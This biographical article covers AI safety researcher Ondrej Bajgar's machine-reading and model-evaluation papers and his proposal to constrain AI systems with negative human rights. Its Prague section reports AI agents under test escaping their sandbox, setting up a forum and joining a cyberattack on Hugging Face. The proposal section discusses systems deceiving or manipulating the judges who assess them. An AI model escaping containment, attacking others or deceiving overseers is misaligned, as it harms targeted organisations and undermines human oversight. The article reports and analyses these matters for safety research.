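# Ondrej Bajgar: from machine learning at IBM Watson to AI safety research at Oxford

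## From mathematics at Warwick to a doctorate at Oxford

Ondrej Bajgar is a machine-learning researcher who works on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). He studied mathematics at the University of Warwick, then spent three years at IBM Watson, IBM's AI arm. He spent the next two years at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research institute at Oxford that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005. In 2020 he joined an Oxford programme leading to a DPhil (Oxford's name for a PhD). Since 2026 he has worked on AI safety at the Czech Technical University in Prague.

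Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program derives its own rules from examples or trial and error, instead of following rules a programmer wrote beforehand. This means people can't simply read the rules to find out what the program will do in an unfamiliar situation. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems act in line with people's intentions and values. Bajgar began with machine learning and came to alignment later.

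The main source for Bajgar's early years is his short self-description in *Our Students*, published by Oxford's doctoral training centre in Autonomous Intelligent Machines and Systems (AIMS CDT), which lists him in the 2020 cohort. He writes that he studied mathematics "with a pinch of economics" at Warwick and then switched into machine learning. He does not give the title or year of his degree.

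Bajgar was a research scientist at IBM Watson, where he says he worked on text understanding, dialogue systems and the methodology of evaluating machine-learning architectures. Research on text understanding tries to build programs that can, for instance, answer questions about a passage they have just processed. Dialogue systems hold conversations. The work on evaluation concerned how researchers can tell whether one model design is really better than another. An online bibliography, *Ondrej Bajgar*, lists at least twelve papers by him, the earliest from 2016.

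The profile gives the length of each job but no calendar dates before 2020. If he held the jobs one after another without a break, he started his two years at FHI around autumn 2018 and his three years at IBM around 2015. These dates are estimates, though the first paper, from 2016, is consistent with them.

### Two years at the Future of Humanity Institute

Bajgar attributes the move from IBM to FHI to "interests and worries around the long-term safety of AI". He doesn't say what event or argument prompted the worries, or whether they grew out of his work at IBM. He wrote this explanation about two years after the move, on entering a doctoral programme, but the change in his subject when he changed employers supports it.

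His title at FHI was Senior Research Scholar, a position within a scheme that FHI's *Research Scholars Programme* describes as "somewhere between a research degree, a residency, and a research fellowship". Scholars received a salary on a two-year contract and kept most of their time for projects they chose themselves. The scheme was organised around what FHI called macrostrategy, which meant working out which actions today matter most for humanity's long-term future. Scholars did not have to write about macrostrategy, or even do research most of the time, but FHI wanted them to consider long-term consequences when choosing their projects.

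Alongside this freedom, scholars had fairly elaborate support. Each met a personal adviser every two weeks. They could join up to four project cycles a year, spending six weeks in each on one question under a supervisor. In the second year they took on a major project of three to six months that was meant to produce something tangible. They also chose their own advisory board, which reviewed their work every quarter. FHI described the programme this way in about 2021, after Bajgar had left, and was revising the structure as it went along, so the details may have differed in his time.

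"Senior" in Bajgar's title referred to experience at entry. Junior and senior scholars at FHI did much the same things, but FHI asked senior scholars for significant previous research experience, either a PhD or a master's degree in a technical subject plus further research. Bajgar's three years of industrial research would explain why he joined as a senior scholar without a doctorate.

FHI advised people who already had a clear idea of their long-term subject to start on it at once among specialists, for example by doing a PhD, rather than join the programme. It recommended the programme to those who wanted to explore before committing to a doctoral topic. Bajgar's path matches the second description, since he arrived with a background in language and model evaluation and a general concern about safety, and left for a doctorate.

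In between, by his own account, he studied "the shareability of AI safety solutions and their suitability for global AI regulation". A safety method that works only in its developer's own system does not make other developers' systems safer, and a regulator can hardly require them to use it. FHI lists his 2019 working paper, "Shared Safety Module", among the programme's highlights. When he joined AIMS, Bajgar wrote that he planned to keep working partly on these areas during his doctorate. The title of his later article on negative human rights mentions both safety and regulation.

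Bajgar also co-organised Summer Academy Discover, a summer school that helps high-school students find a direction for their future. FHI lists the school's 2019 and 2020 sessions among the programmes that research scholars ran or helped to run.

Bajgar belonged to the first group to complete the scheme. FHI's *Next steps for departing research scholars* announced that ten scholars were leaving that autumn, eight of whom were willing to make their plans public. The notice is undated, but Bajgar's AIMS cohort places it in 2020. Among the eight, Chris van Merwijk went to FHI's own AI safety team, Carina Prunkl to a new Oxford institute for ethics in AI, and Ozzie Gooen received $200,000 to run his own research institute. Bajgar was the only one about to begin a doctorate, though Cassidy Nelson was finishing one.

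### The doctorate: funding, start date and supervisors

According to the same notice, the DPhil was funded jointly by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the British public funder for those subjects, and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Bajgar kept a formal tie to FHI as a DPhil affiliate, though the institute did not say what this involved. The affiliation cannot have lasted beyond 2024, when FHI closed. An online aggregator of grant records also lists a smaller payment to Bajgar, $11,579 in 2022, from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund for work on risks to humanity's long-term future.

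AIMS students work on robotics, computer vision, control and many kinds of machine learning, and the centre does not specialise in AI safety. Of the fifteen people AIMS CDT lists in its 2020 cohort, only Bajgar gives the long-term safety of AI as a motive. Students with an interest in the subject had joined before him, however. Jan Brauner, who entered in 2019, names AI safety as a main research interest, and James Fox came the same year from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge centre that studies threats of human extinction.

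Bajgar's doctoral project was titled "Learning for safety". The engineer Konstantinos Gatsis lists it on his research group's page, *Current members*, with Alessandro Abate and Michael Osborne as co-supervisors. Gatsis dates the project from October 2021, a year after Bajgar joined AIMS. The most likely explanation is that Bajgar followed the usual pattern of British doctoral training centres, in which students spend a first year on courses and short projects before settling on a thesis and its supervisors. However, all four doctoral students on Gatsis's list have the same starting month, so the date may have more to do with when Gatsis began to supervise at Oxford than with Bajgar's progress.

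Most of the papers that followed concern how a machine can learn what people want by observing what they do. This is a narrower topic than "learning for safety", which could cover almost anything in the field. Readers need two terms to follow these papers and to see why three supervisors from different specialisms made sense.

A reward function scores each action in each situation, and so defines what an agent should achieve. A policy determines which action the agent takes in each situation. Suppose a cleaning robot earns 10 points for reaching a dirty room and loses 1 point for every minute on the way. A direct route past a vase takes four minutes and scores 6, while a detour takes six minutes and scores 4, so the best policy is to take the direct route. Now suppose the robot has a one-in-four chance of knocking the vase over on that route, and the owner would give up 20 points to keep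 it whole. Once the reward function includes that loss, the direct route scores 6 minus 5, or 1 point, on average, and the detour becomes the better choice.

In the first case, the robot planned correctly. It found the best policy for the scores it had, but the scores left out something the owner cared about. This is a small example of the alignment problem, and it shows why a researcher with Bajgar's worries might want to infer the reward function from people's behaviour instead of trusting a programmer to write it out in full.

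Gatsis's research combines control theory and machine learning. Control theory is the mathematics of steering a system, such as an aircraft or a power grid, by measuring its state and making corrections. The controller that makes these corrections is in effect a policy. The other doctoral projects listed in *Current members* have titles such as "Secure optimization and control" and "Data-based control".

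Abate, of Oxford's computer science department, specialises in verification and control. Verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement, for example that a robot never enters a forbidden area. Abate has also supervised work very close to Bajgar's subject, including Skalse's Oxford thesis (2025), *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. Partial identifiability means that many different reward functions can account for the same behaviour, and misspecification means that the learner's assumptions about how people turn their goals into actions are wrong.

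Osborne's field is Bayesian machine learning, in which a program starts from degrees of belief and revises them by the laws of probability as evidence comes in. The best guide to this work is *Maike Osborne*, a profile from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The person profiled has the same surname, university and field as Bajgar's supervisor. Osborne is currently interested in measuring AI systems. Nobody can test a system in every situation, so Osborne treats evaluation as experimental design, in which the tester chooses what to measure next based on existing beliefs and the resources each measurement would take. Bajgar's two papers of 2025 address much the same question for people, namely which situation a human expert should demonstrate next. The profile is recent and describes Osborne's current work, so it cannot show who influenced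 whom.

### Prague, 2026

The most recent dated evidence of Bajgar's position is in the notes to an episode of the Czech weekly Respekt's podcast, *Umělá inteligence na útěku* ("Artificial intelligence on the run"), dated 8 September 2026. The host, journalist Štěpán Sedláček, introduces him as a mathematician and AI safety researcher who spent a long time at Oxford and IBM and who has studied AI safety at the Czech Technical University in Prague (ČVUT) since some point in 2026. A host's introduction is good evidence of where Bajgar works but poor evidence of the terms of his post. Sedláček gives no job title or department, and no university page has been found that provides these details.

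It is also unclear whether Bajgar has completed the DPhil. Respekt describes his time at Oxford as over but does not mention a degree. AIMS has since added students who entered as late as 2025, but it still shows the text Bajgar wrote when he arrived, which refers to the doctorate as still to come. No thesis of his has turned up in Oxford's online archive, but a thesis can take time to appear there.

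The podcast's main subject is an incident in July 2026, in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI escaped from their isolated environment, set up a discussion forum and joined in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Bajgar told Respekt that the incident was a warning. He argued that AI systems' abilities are already extraordinarily advanced, that safety measures and alignment with human values are not where they should be, and that the incident also reveals something about how seriously the companies building these systems take safety. He was also a guest on another Respekt podcast, *AI začíná tvořit samu sebe* ("AI is beginning to create itself"), where he discussed AI development and the race between the United States and China with Stanislav Fort, Kristina Fort and Josef Šlerka.

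## Machine reading and model comparison at IBM Watson

Bajgar worked on text understanding and model evaluation at IBM Watson's laboratory in Prague. Rudolf Kadlec and Jan Kleindienst co-authored all four main papers with him.

Kleindienst had directed the laboratory since 2008, according to *Ing. Jan Kleindienst, Ph.D*, a profile from TA ČR, the Czech state agency that funds applied research. From 2014 the laboratory concentrated on AI services that IBM sold over the internet, such as speech recognition, translation and automated assistants. The online bibliography *Rudolf Kadlec* shows that Kadlec had worked with Kleindienst on dialogue systems since at least 2014. Kadlec was first author of two of the four papers and later moved to DeepMind. A fourth colleague, Martin Schmid, worked at IBM as a student. He later co-created DeepStack, the first program to beat professional poker players,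 according to UK Forum's *From Poker, to Google, to the New York Stock Exchange*.

In their slides *Machine Learning Projects at IBM Watson Prague*, Kadlec and Bajgar (2017) wrote that the group aimed to use machine learning to improve dialogue systems and question answering from both documents and structured databases.

### The Attention Sum Reader

Researchers at the time often tested machine reading with fill-in-the-blank questions. They took a passage, removed one word from a related sentence, and had a program choose the missing word from a list of candidates. A computer can generate hundreds of thousands of these questions without human help, which suits neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers adjusted during training.

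The two dominant collections came from DeepMind and Facebook. DeepMind made its collection from CNN and Daily Mail news articles by removing a name from one of the summary sentences at the top of each page. It also replaced all the names with arbitrary labels, so that general knowledge about a celebrity wouldn't help. Facebook's Children's Book Test used twenty consecutive sentences from a story as the passage and the next sentence as the question, with ten candidate answers.

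*Text Understanding with the Attention Sum Reader Network* (Kadlec, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) presents a model designed around the fact that the answer always appears in the passage. The model first converts every word into a vector (a list of numbers). A recurrent network, which processes words one at a time and carries information forward, then runs over the passage in both directions and produces a new vector for each position that reflects the words on either side. Another recurrent network condenses the question into a single vector of the same length.

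Next, the model scores each position by multiplying its vector by the question's vector, number by number, and adding up the products. It converts the scores into shares that sum to 1. If f(i) is the vector at position i and g is the question's vector, the share of position i is

s(i) = exp(f(i) · g) / (the sum of exp(f(k) · g) over all positions k)

Finally, the model adds up the shares of every position where the same word occurs and picks the word with the highest total.

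Suppose the passage is "Pavel borrowed Marta's bicycle. Jana waited at the station while Pavel rode there", and the question is "___ cycled to the station". Suppose also that only the names count, and that their four positions score 1.0 (Pavel), 0 (Marta), 1.5 (Jana) and 1.3 (Pavel). Their shares are then 23%, 8%, 38% and 31%. Jana has the highest single share, perhaps because her name is close to "station". But Pavel's two shares add up to 54%, so the model correctly answers "Pavel".

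Earlier models instead used the shares to blend the vectors of the most relevant words into one, then looked for the candidate closest to the blend. As an example of how this can fail, Kadlec and colleagues describe a passage that mentions UFO sightings in January and March. If the question asks for the month of a sighting, the blend lies between the two months, and the closest word may well be "February", whereas their model would choose January or March.

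The simpler method can't give an answer that is missing from the passage, and because it adds up shares, it favours words that occur often. In one of the team's examples, the model chose a wrong name that appeared seven times instead of the right one, which appeared three times. Accuracy fell markedly when the correct answer was one of the rarer candidates.

The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly, next to the best competing result that the team listed in 2016.

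| Test | Best competitor | Reader, single model | Reader, best ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 72.9 | 69.5 | 75.4 |
| Daily Mail | 75.8 | 73.9 | 77.7 |
| Children's Book Test, names | 66.6 | 68.6 | 71.0 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 63.0 | 63.4 | 68.9 |

An ensemble averages the predictions of many separately trained copies of the model, in this case between 14 and 84. Only the ensembles set records on all four tests. A single copy did worse than the best competitors on the news articles, including the Daily Mail, where the best competitor there was also a single model. The news results are therefore good evidence that averaging helps but weak evidence that the design was better. A single copy did beat the earlier models on the book questions, though by only 0.4 points on common nouns.

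These scores are now of historical interest because large language models, which use a different kind of network called a transformer, have replaced readers of this type. Researchers now test the newer models on much harder questions and on long practical tasks.

### More data for the same model

Other teams soon improved on the reader by changing its design. In *Embracing data abundance*, Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2016) instead kept the design and trained it on far more text. They built a dataset called BookTest using Facebook's method for the Children's Book Test, but with thousands of out-of-copyright books instead of 108. BookTest had 14.1 million training questions, over 60 times as many as the original. They removed all editions of the books in Facebook's test set so that the model could not have memorised the answers. Bajgar and Kadlec contributed equally to the paper.

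On Facebook's test questions, the best ensemble improved from 71.0% to 78.4% for names and from 68.9% to 83.7% for common nouns. The best new designs from other teams, trained on the original data, had added 1.0 and 2.1 points. The comparison is slightly inexact because the team also limited the model's vocabulary to cope with the extra text, and some copies of the model in the new ensemble processed the question before the passage. These small changes are unlikely to explain the 14.8-point gain on common nouns. A single model gained even more on those questions, improving from 63.4% to 80.8%.

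The new books were also a worse match for the test than the original training data. When the team trained on a sample of BookTest only as large as Facebook's set, accuracy fell by around 10%. The extra data in the full BookTest more than made up for this, but training took about two weeks on one graphics processor, compared with about two hours for the original set.

Facebook had measured human accuracy at 81.6% on both kinds of question. The ensemble exceeded this for common nouns but not for names (the paper's introduction reverses this). To find out how much room for improvement remained, Bajgar and colleagues gave 100 questions that the ensemble had got wrong to ten people from their laboratory, none of them native English speakers. They correctly answered 66% of the questions about names and 82% of those about common nouns. The study was small, and the participants knew that a machine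 had failed on these questions, which may have made them try harder. But it shows that people could answer many of the remaining questions, and it suggests that Facebook's figure underestimated human ability.

### A well-tuned older model

If more data can matter more than a new design, so might other things that researchers change along with the design. The Prague group was interested in this before Bajgar's first paper. *Understanding natural text with neural networks*, by Kadlec, Schmid and colleagues, lists a 2015 paper of theirs on improved baselines for dialogue, which are the simple or older models that a new one has to beat.

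Kadlec, Bajgar and Kleindienst (2017), in *Knowledge Base Completion*, gave an older model this kind of second chance. A knowledge base stores facts as triples, such as "Prague, capital of, Czechia", and the task is to fill in a missing entry. The team chose DistMult, one of the simplest models for the job. It gives every entity and every relation a vector, and scores a triple by multiplying the three vectors together number by number and adding up the results:

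score = h₁r₁t₁ + h₂r₂t₂ + … + hₙrₙtₙ

Here h is the first entity, r the relation and t the second entity. Swapping h and t leaves the score unchanged, so DistMult gives the false statement "Czechia, capital of, Prague" the same score as the true statement "Prague, capital of, Czechia".

Even so, DistMult did very well once the team had tuned it. The usual measure was how often the right answer appeared among a model's ten highest-ranked answers. On FB15k, a standard test drawn from the Freebase knowledge base, DistMult's inventors had reported 57.7%, and later teams had raised this to 82.4% by adjusting the training. The Prague group reached 89.3% with one model and 90.4% with an ensemble. By this measure, DistMult beat 27 of the 29 models in the comparison.

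Much of the gain came from raising the batch size, a training setting unrelated to the model's design. Batch size is the number of examples a program processes before it adjusts its parameters, and raising it from 16 to 2,048 added 14.2 points.

DistMult's flaw did show up on another test, WN18, which comes from a database of relations between words. The ensemble's ten best guesses included the right answer 95.0% of the time, close to the top scores, but its first guess was right only 78.4% of the time, compared with 93.6% for a newer model called ComplEx. ComplEx can represent relations that run in only one direction, so the newer design was a real improvement for this kind of data.

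Kadlec and colleagues did not retune the newer models, which might have improved just as much with retuning. Their result therefore leaves open whether the newer designs were better, but it does show that the published scores were poor evidence that they were. The team called the work preliminary and asked for a large study comparing the models on equal terms. Three years later, another group borrowed the title for *Knowledge Base Completion: Baseline strikes back (Again)* (2020).

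### The expected best of n runs

Luck can also distort comparisons. Training usually starts from random numbers and takes the examples in random order, so the same design with the same settings scores differently each time. Researchers commonly trained several copies, picked the one that did best on a validation set (questions kept aside for this choice), and published its score on a separate test set.

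In *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018) argued that this practice is statistically unsound. The more copies a team trains, the better its best one is likely to be, so a team with more computers can publish a higher score for the same design. Readers could not correct for this because most papers did not give the number of runs. No one can refute such a result either, because a hundred worse runs would not prove that the good one never happened. The group had followed much the same practice itself. It trained 67 versions in search of good settings before reporting its single-model scores for BookTest, although it disclosed that number.

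To measure the role of luck, the team trained the Attention Sum Reader 370 times with the same settings, and ResNet, a well-known image-recognition network, 74 times. The middle half of the scores spanned 1.20 points for the Attention Sum Reader and 0.98 for ResNet. The typical gaps between neighbouring published results on the same two tests were smaller, at 1.15 and 0.86 points. A new design could therefore appear better than an earlier one by chance.

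When the team also varied the reading model's settings at random, the expected score of the best run rose from 61.3% with one run to 63.3% with five.

Their remedy was to report the expected score of the best of n runs, which they called Boo_n, with n fixed in advance. A team carries out m runs, where m is at least n and preferably much larger, and ranks them from worst to best on the validation set. If x(j) is the test score of the run ranked j, then

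Boo_n = the sum over j = 1, …, m of [(j/m)ⁿ − ((j−1)/m)ⁿ] × x(j)

The bracket is the probability that the run ranked j is the best of n runs drawn at random from the m. The probability that all n draws rank j or lower is (j/m)ⁿ. Subtracting the probability that they all rank below j leaves the probability that the highest rank drawn is j.

Take four runs with test scores of 60, 64, 62 and 66, in order of their validation rank, and let n be 2. The weights are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, so

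Boo₂ = (1×60 + 3×64 + 5×62 + 7×66) / 16 = 1024 / 16 = 64

The usual practice would be to publish 66, while the plain average is 63. The formula allows the same run to be drawn twice, which lowers the result slightly. Drawing two different runs each time would give 64.3. The difference between the two methods shrinks as m grows.

If the scores follow a bell curve, a shorter formula applies:

Boo_n = μ + ρσc

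Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the test scores, ρ is the correlation between validation and test scores, and c depends only on n (about 1.16 for n = 5). Picking the run with the best validation score therefore helps only as far as validation scores predict test scores. In the experiments with fixed settings, the correlations were only 0.10 and 0.18. At a correlation of 0.1, the run picked from five would on average score only about 0.12 standard deviations above the mean, which is little better than a run picked at random.

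Bajgar and colleagues recommended Boo_n for developers who will train several models and use the best, but thought those who can train only one should look at typical performance, as measured by the mean or median. Researchers using Boo_n must choose n, which gives them some room to pick a value that makes their results look better, though the team expected each field to settle on one. Because Boo_n is an estimate, the team recommended publishing a confidence interval with it and, ideally, the results of every run.

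A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the runs are independent. This holds if researchers pick settings at random, but not if they use earlier results to choose the next settings, as they usually do when tuning carefully. Boo_n would not have revealed the problem with DistMult, whose earlier scores were low because of poor settings, not bad luck. The two papers address different causes of unfair comparison, and a researcher would need to deal with both.

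### Dialogue agents built by planning

Bajgar's IBM work also led to two papers in 2019 on customer-service and similar chatbots. Companies usually had to write out every possible path through a conversation by hand. A program that learned from examples would avoid this work, but its answers could be unpredictable, which is a problem in areas such as health or finance. In *Generating Dialogue Agents via Automated Planning* (Botea, Muise and colleagues, 2019), designers described only the individual steps, including when each one applies and what might result, and planning software worked out the whole conversation. In a human-resources product, one program of 1,166 lines replaced four totalling 3,702.

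*Planning for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Muise, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) extended this into a complete system for designing and running such agents. In its car-inspection example, seven actions were enough to generate a conversation plan with 63 nodes and 272 connections. Bajgar was one of twelve authors on the earlier paper and one of nine on the later one, and neither paper describes his part in the work. The later paper lists him at the Future of Humanity Institute, with a note that he had done the work at IBM.

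## The proposal to base AI safety on negative human rights

At FHI, Bajgar studied which AI safety solutions developers could share with one another and which could support global regulation. It is hard for a solution to do both, because governments agree most easily on principles vague enough to suit everyone, and these are too vague for engineers to implement.

Bajgar's fullest answer is *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022), an article he wrote with Jan Horenovsky, a legal scholar at Charles University in Prague. They proposed that AI systems should treat negative human rights as limits on whatever goal they pursue. A negative right, such as the right to life, is a right not to suffer interference. They submitted the article to the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in August 2022, and the journal published it in April 2023. They also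 wrote a short version for lawyers, *Narrow Rules are not Enough* (2022), which appeared on Verfassungsblog.

### Why negative rights

Bajgar and Horenovsky begin by arguing that general systems need general principles. A manufacturer can list most of what might go wrong with a robotic vacuum cleaner, but nobody can do this for a system that works in many settings and finds solutions its designers never considered. They give the example of recommender systems, which choose what a website shows each user. These systems have the narrow goal of keeping people on the site. According to some critics, they achieve it in a way that harms users, by pushing them towards extreme views that make them more predictable and so easier to keep.

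Companies can't easily tell in advance what general principles forbid. For this reason, Bajgar and Horenovsky accept in the Verfassungsblog version that specific rules are still necessary, with human rights covering whatever the rules miss. They therefore make the more modest claim that specific rules are not enough, which is easier to defend.

The next premise is that binding rules need widely accepted principles. Bajgar and Horenovsky want international regulation because some harms from AI cross borders, and they doubt that states will agree to values they don't already hold. This rules out teaching every system a full set of human values, because people disagree about those values within and between countries.

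A core of negative rights looks more promising. China's constitution and the African and American regional conventions recognise some of them, and criminal law nearly everywhere protects life, bodily safety and property. States can support these rights for different reasons. Bajgar and Horenovsky borrow the philosopher John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religious, ethical or political views support the same protections.

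A right on paper is weak evidence that a government will honour it, and some governments violate even these rights. Bajgar and Horenovsky reply that no government, however authoritarian, wants dangerous machines violating rights in its streets without its direction. This is convincing for a delivery robot that injures a passer-by, but less so for surveillance or censorship, where the government may operate the system and want the result. The proposal covers only civilian AI and excludes military and other security uses, where states would probably disagree most.

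Bajgar and Horenovsky leave out positive rights, such as the right to education, because providing these is naturally the state's job. A stock-trading program, for example, should not have to supply health care. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, since a right to health care also implies that nobody may block a patient's way to the hospital. They would include such protections where states agree on them.

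Bajgar and Horenovsky describe the philosopher Iason Gabriel's view as the closest to their own. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel had already observed that negative rights have wide support but cover little. He also pointed out that human rights doctrine mainly concerns how states treat individuals, so its requirements for a machine are unclear. Bajgar and Horenovsky respond that courts in some countries, mainly in Europe, already apply constitutional rights to private parties. Extending them to AI would continue that practice, but a convention would still have to specify who is responsible for a violation.

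The last step is to turn these rights into constraints that take priority over the system's own goal. For example, a system told to keep a house clean could do so by getting rid of the people who live there, but the constraints would forbid this even if it were the most effective method. Because the constraints do not depend on the goal, a regulator could require them of every system and leave owners free to choose what their systems do. Developers of similar systems could also share the work of building and testing the constraints.

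Bajgar and Horenovsky acknowledge that this solves only part of the problem. A system that violates nobody's rights may still be useless or do its job badly, so it also needs a good positive goal, which it might get by learning its operator's preferences. They also expect an objection from utilitarians, who judge actions by their total effect on wellbeing and may see any fixed constraint as an obstacle to the best outcome. They answer that few acceptable ethical theories recommend a future full of rights violations, so little would be lost by imposing the constraints, and that the same constraints would restrain systems with worse goals.

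### Letting a court define compliance

Human rights charters are short and abstract, partly because abstraction helps states agree. A programmer can't tell from "Everyone has the right to liberty" what to forbid. Bajgar and Horenovsky therefore define a behaviour as compliant with human rights if a particular adjudication system, meaning courts or similar bodies that give a final ruling, would judge it compliant. The definition also covers hypothetical behaviour, so an AI system can apply it to a plan before acting.

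A court usually has to decide which rights are relevant, whether the behaviour interferes with them, and whether the law justifies the interference. The last question matters most when rights conflict. Lawyers distinguish rules, which either apply or don't, from principles, which a court weighs against each other. The ban on torture is a rule with no exceptions. Free speech and privacy are principles, and Bajgar and Horenovsky cite them as an example of a conflict that nobody can settle in advance.

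An AI system that moderates a website might find that a user has posted a mayor's medical file, which shows that the mayor hid an illness that kept them from working for months. Leaving the post up interferes with the mayor's privacy, while deleting it interferes with the user's freedom of speech. A court would ask how much the public needs to know and whether a milder measure would be enough. The system might estimate a 60% chance that the court would find a violation if the whole file stayed up, 30% if the system deleted the post, and 4% if it hid the medical details but left the fact of the long absence. Hiding the details is then the best option if the possible violations are equally serious. If the file had belonged to a private citizen, deleting the post might have carried almost no risk.

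Even 4% is far more risk than Bajgar and Horenovsky would tolerate. When a system is uncertain, they want it to choose a plan that is clearly permissible, do nothing if that is safe, or ask a human. Here doing nothing leaves the file online, so the system would have to ask. Constraints on interference are easiest to follow when doing nothing is harmless, which is often not the case for a moderator or a car in traffic.

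Courts also disagree with one another. Bajgar and Horenovsky would let rulings vary somewhat between regions, and suggest that a system can stay safe by avoiding anything that might count as a violation anywhere. This works for the core rights, since a robot loses little by following the strictest rule on physical injury, but it works badly for speech and privacy, because the strictest protection of one may violate the other.

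A deeper problem is that a court cannot be wrong under this definition. If judges approve a cruel practice, a system that follows their ruling still complies with the definition. Bajgar and Horenovsky describe their approach as a practical legal instrument, not a theory of morality, and they want courts and lawmakers to be able to overturn old decisions as views change. This would let them correct errors later, but it wouldn't protect the people harmed in the meantime.

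### Predicting the ruling

The definition turns compliance into a task that suits machine learning. A model would take a description of a system's plan and the situation, and estimate how likely the court is to find a violation and how serious it would be. Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest that the system could first predict the effects of its plan and then classify them.

The training examples could come from court judgments, of which the European Court of Human Rights alone has issued more than 60,000, or from human supervisors rating real or imagined behaviour. A few requirements, such as a minimum distance between a robot and any person, could be written as exact rules. Bajgar and Horenovsky also tried GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. When they described a plan to make users more predictable by showing them conspiracy videos, its answer was that the plan violated freedom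 of thought. They presented this as an illustration and said such abilities were not yet robust.

Language models have since become much better at legal reasoning. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, reported that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's later model o3 earned several A+ grades. This supports Bajgar and Horenovsky's expectation that the technology would improve. Exams are only indirect evidence, though, because answering an exam question well is different from accurately forecasting a ruling.

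Past rulings are imperfect training material as well. Critics of an early program for predicting European human rights judgments objected that it used documents released with the decisions. Bajgar and Horenovsky accept that a court's account of the facts may already lean towards its conclusion. A system judging its own plan would not have such hints. Most past defendants were people, companies or governments, so the rulings include few examples of the unfamiliar harms that motivated the proposal. For cases without precedent, Bajgar and Horenovsky would add new training examples and advisory opinions from the adjudicators.

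They list their reliance on strong future AI as another limitation. They hope that the most dangerous systems will be those best at predicting the consequences of their actions, and that such systems will predict harm to people's rights about equally well. If a system can't, they expect testing to reveal it, and its developers would then need other precautions.

### Why the penalty is finite

Nearly every action carries some tiny risk of violating a right. If a violation counted as infinitely bad, even a one-in-a-billion chance of causing one would outweigh any benefit, and the system could do nothing. Courts avoid this problem because the penalties they impose are finite, even for breaking an absolute prohibition. Bajgar and Horenovsky do the same in the reward function by subtracting a large but finite penalty, multiplied by the probability of a violation. They set its size at

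penalty = R / p

Here R is the highest reward the system could earn from its main task. They describe p as the probability with which the system should respect the right, but this appears to be a slip, because the formula works only if p is the highest probability of a violation that the designers will tolerate.

If R is 100 points and p is 1 in 10,000, the penalty is 1,000,000 points. A plan with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a violation then loses 1,000 points on average, which is more than the task can earn, so the system does better by doing nothing. A plan with a 1-in-a-million chance loses only 1 point on average and may go ahead if it earns more than that. With p as they word it, say 0.9999, the penalty would be only about 100 points, and a plan that earned the full 100 would be worth carrying out even if it were 90% certain to violate someone's rights.

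Less serious violations would carry smaller penalties, and the system would block any plan whose overall risk exceeded a fixed limit. Bajgar and Horenovsky cite the rate of American road deaths, about 1.3 a year for every 10,000 registered vehicles, as a rough guide to the risk society accepts from another technology. They think advanced AI might do far better.

The arithmetic depends on accurate estimates. A system that estimates a risk of 1 in 1,000 as 1 in a million will carry out a plan it should have rejected. Such small probabilities are hard to check in situations that have rarely or never occurred. Bajgar and Horenovsky would like mathematical guarantees on the size of the error but do not provide any.

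The formula also needs a ceiling on the task's reward, but some goals have no natural ceiling, a problem Bajgar and Horenovsky leave unsolved. Their example is an owner who wants as many happy descendants as possible. A capped scale might give 90 points for 100 descendants and 99 points for 1,000. The owner may prefer a 25% chance of 1,000 descendants to a 50% chance of 100, but the system would choose the 50% chance of 100, because it is worth 45 points on the capped scale and the other option is worth 24.75.

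Bajgar and Horenovsky would train the whole system on its task reward and the penalty together, because a system trained only on its task may settle on the nearest plan that gets past a separate filter. Joint training makes safety solutions harder to share than Bajgar's FHI work might suggest, since a developer couldn't simply attach a finished module to an existing system. It also doesn't remove the danger, because a system can still score well by finding harmful plans that the module penalizes too little.

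The system could also score well by deceiving or manipulating the judges. One idea from Bajgar and Horenovsky is to have the system predict a plan's consequences and then decide at random whether to carry the plan out. If the plan goes ahead, people can check the prediction. If it doesn't, a later and better-equipped adjudication body can judge the plan without having been influenced by the system's actions. They call manipulation one of the main open challenges and note that other approaches to AI safety share it. That is a fair defence against rival proposals, but it doesn't solve the problem. They also say that they offer no concrete technical solutions, only a way of framing the task for later research.

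### The proposed international system

Bajgar and Horenovsky call their plan for regulation exploratory. States would first agree, probably under the United Nations, on a convention listing the protected rights, although a smaller group of countries could start and let others join. National law would make the manufacturers and operators of AI systems responsible for violations. For powerful systems, the law could also require a safeguard against users who order a violation.

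National courts would handle most disputes with companies. A specialised international agency could monitor AI systems, settle disputes between states and run a hierarchy of commissions, in which lower bodies could ask higher ones for guidance on new questions. The commissions would use AI tools to keep up with the systems they judged. They could also revise earlier rulings when long-term harm or deception became known, so that an early ruling would not protect a system from later scrutiny.

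Only a small minority of cases would reach these bodies. Private firms would carry out most of the work by supplying training examples, auditing systems and selling ready-made modules for recognising risks to rights. Bajgar and Horenovsky cite Bajgar's 2019 working paper on shared safety modules here, explicitly linking the proposal to the FHI research. The arrangement would spread the cost, but many systems would depend on a private firm's approximation of how a court would rule, and an error in a popular module would affect every system that used it. Bajgar and Horenovsky want strict government oversight of these firms.

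They expect negotiators to try to weaken the list of rights, and they concede that a country could ignore the convention. Their model is the control of nuclear weapons, which they consider mostly successful. They also see a risk that judges might take over decisions that belong to politicians. To limit it, they would leave some discretion to national bodies and build in checks and balances.

### Reception and later work

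In 2024 the proceedings of IJCAI, a major AI conference, reprinted the abstract of Bajgar and Horenovsky's article. No known published critique is devoted to the article, so most of the recorded objections come from the two authors themselves.

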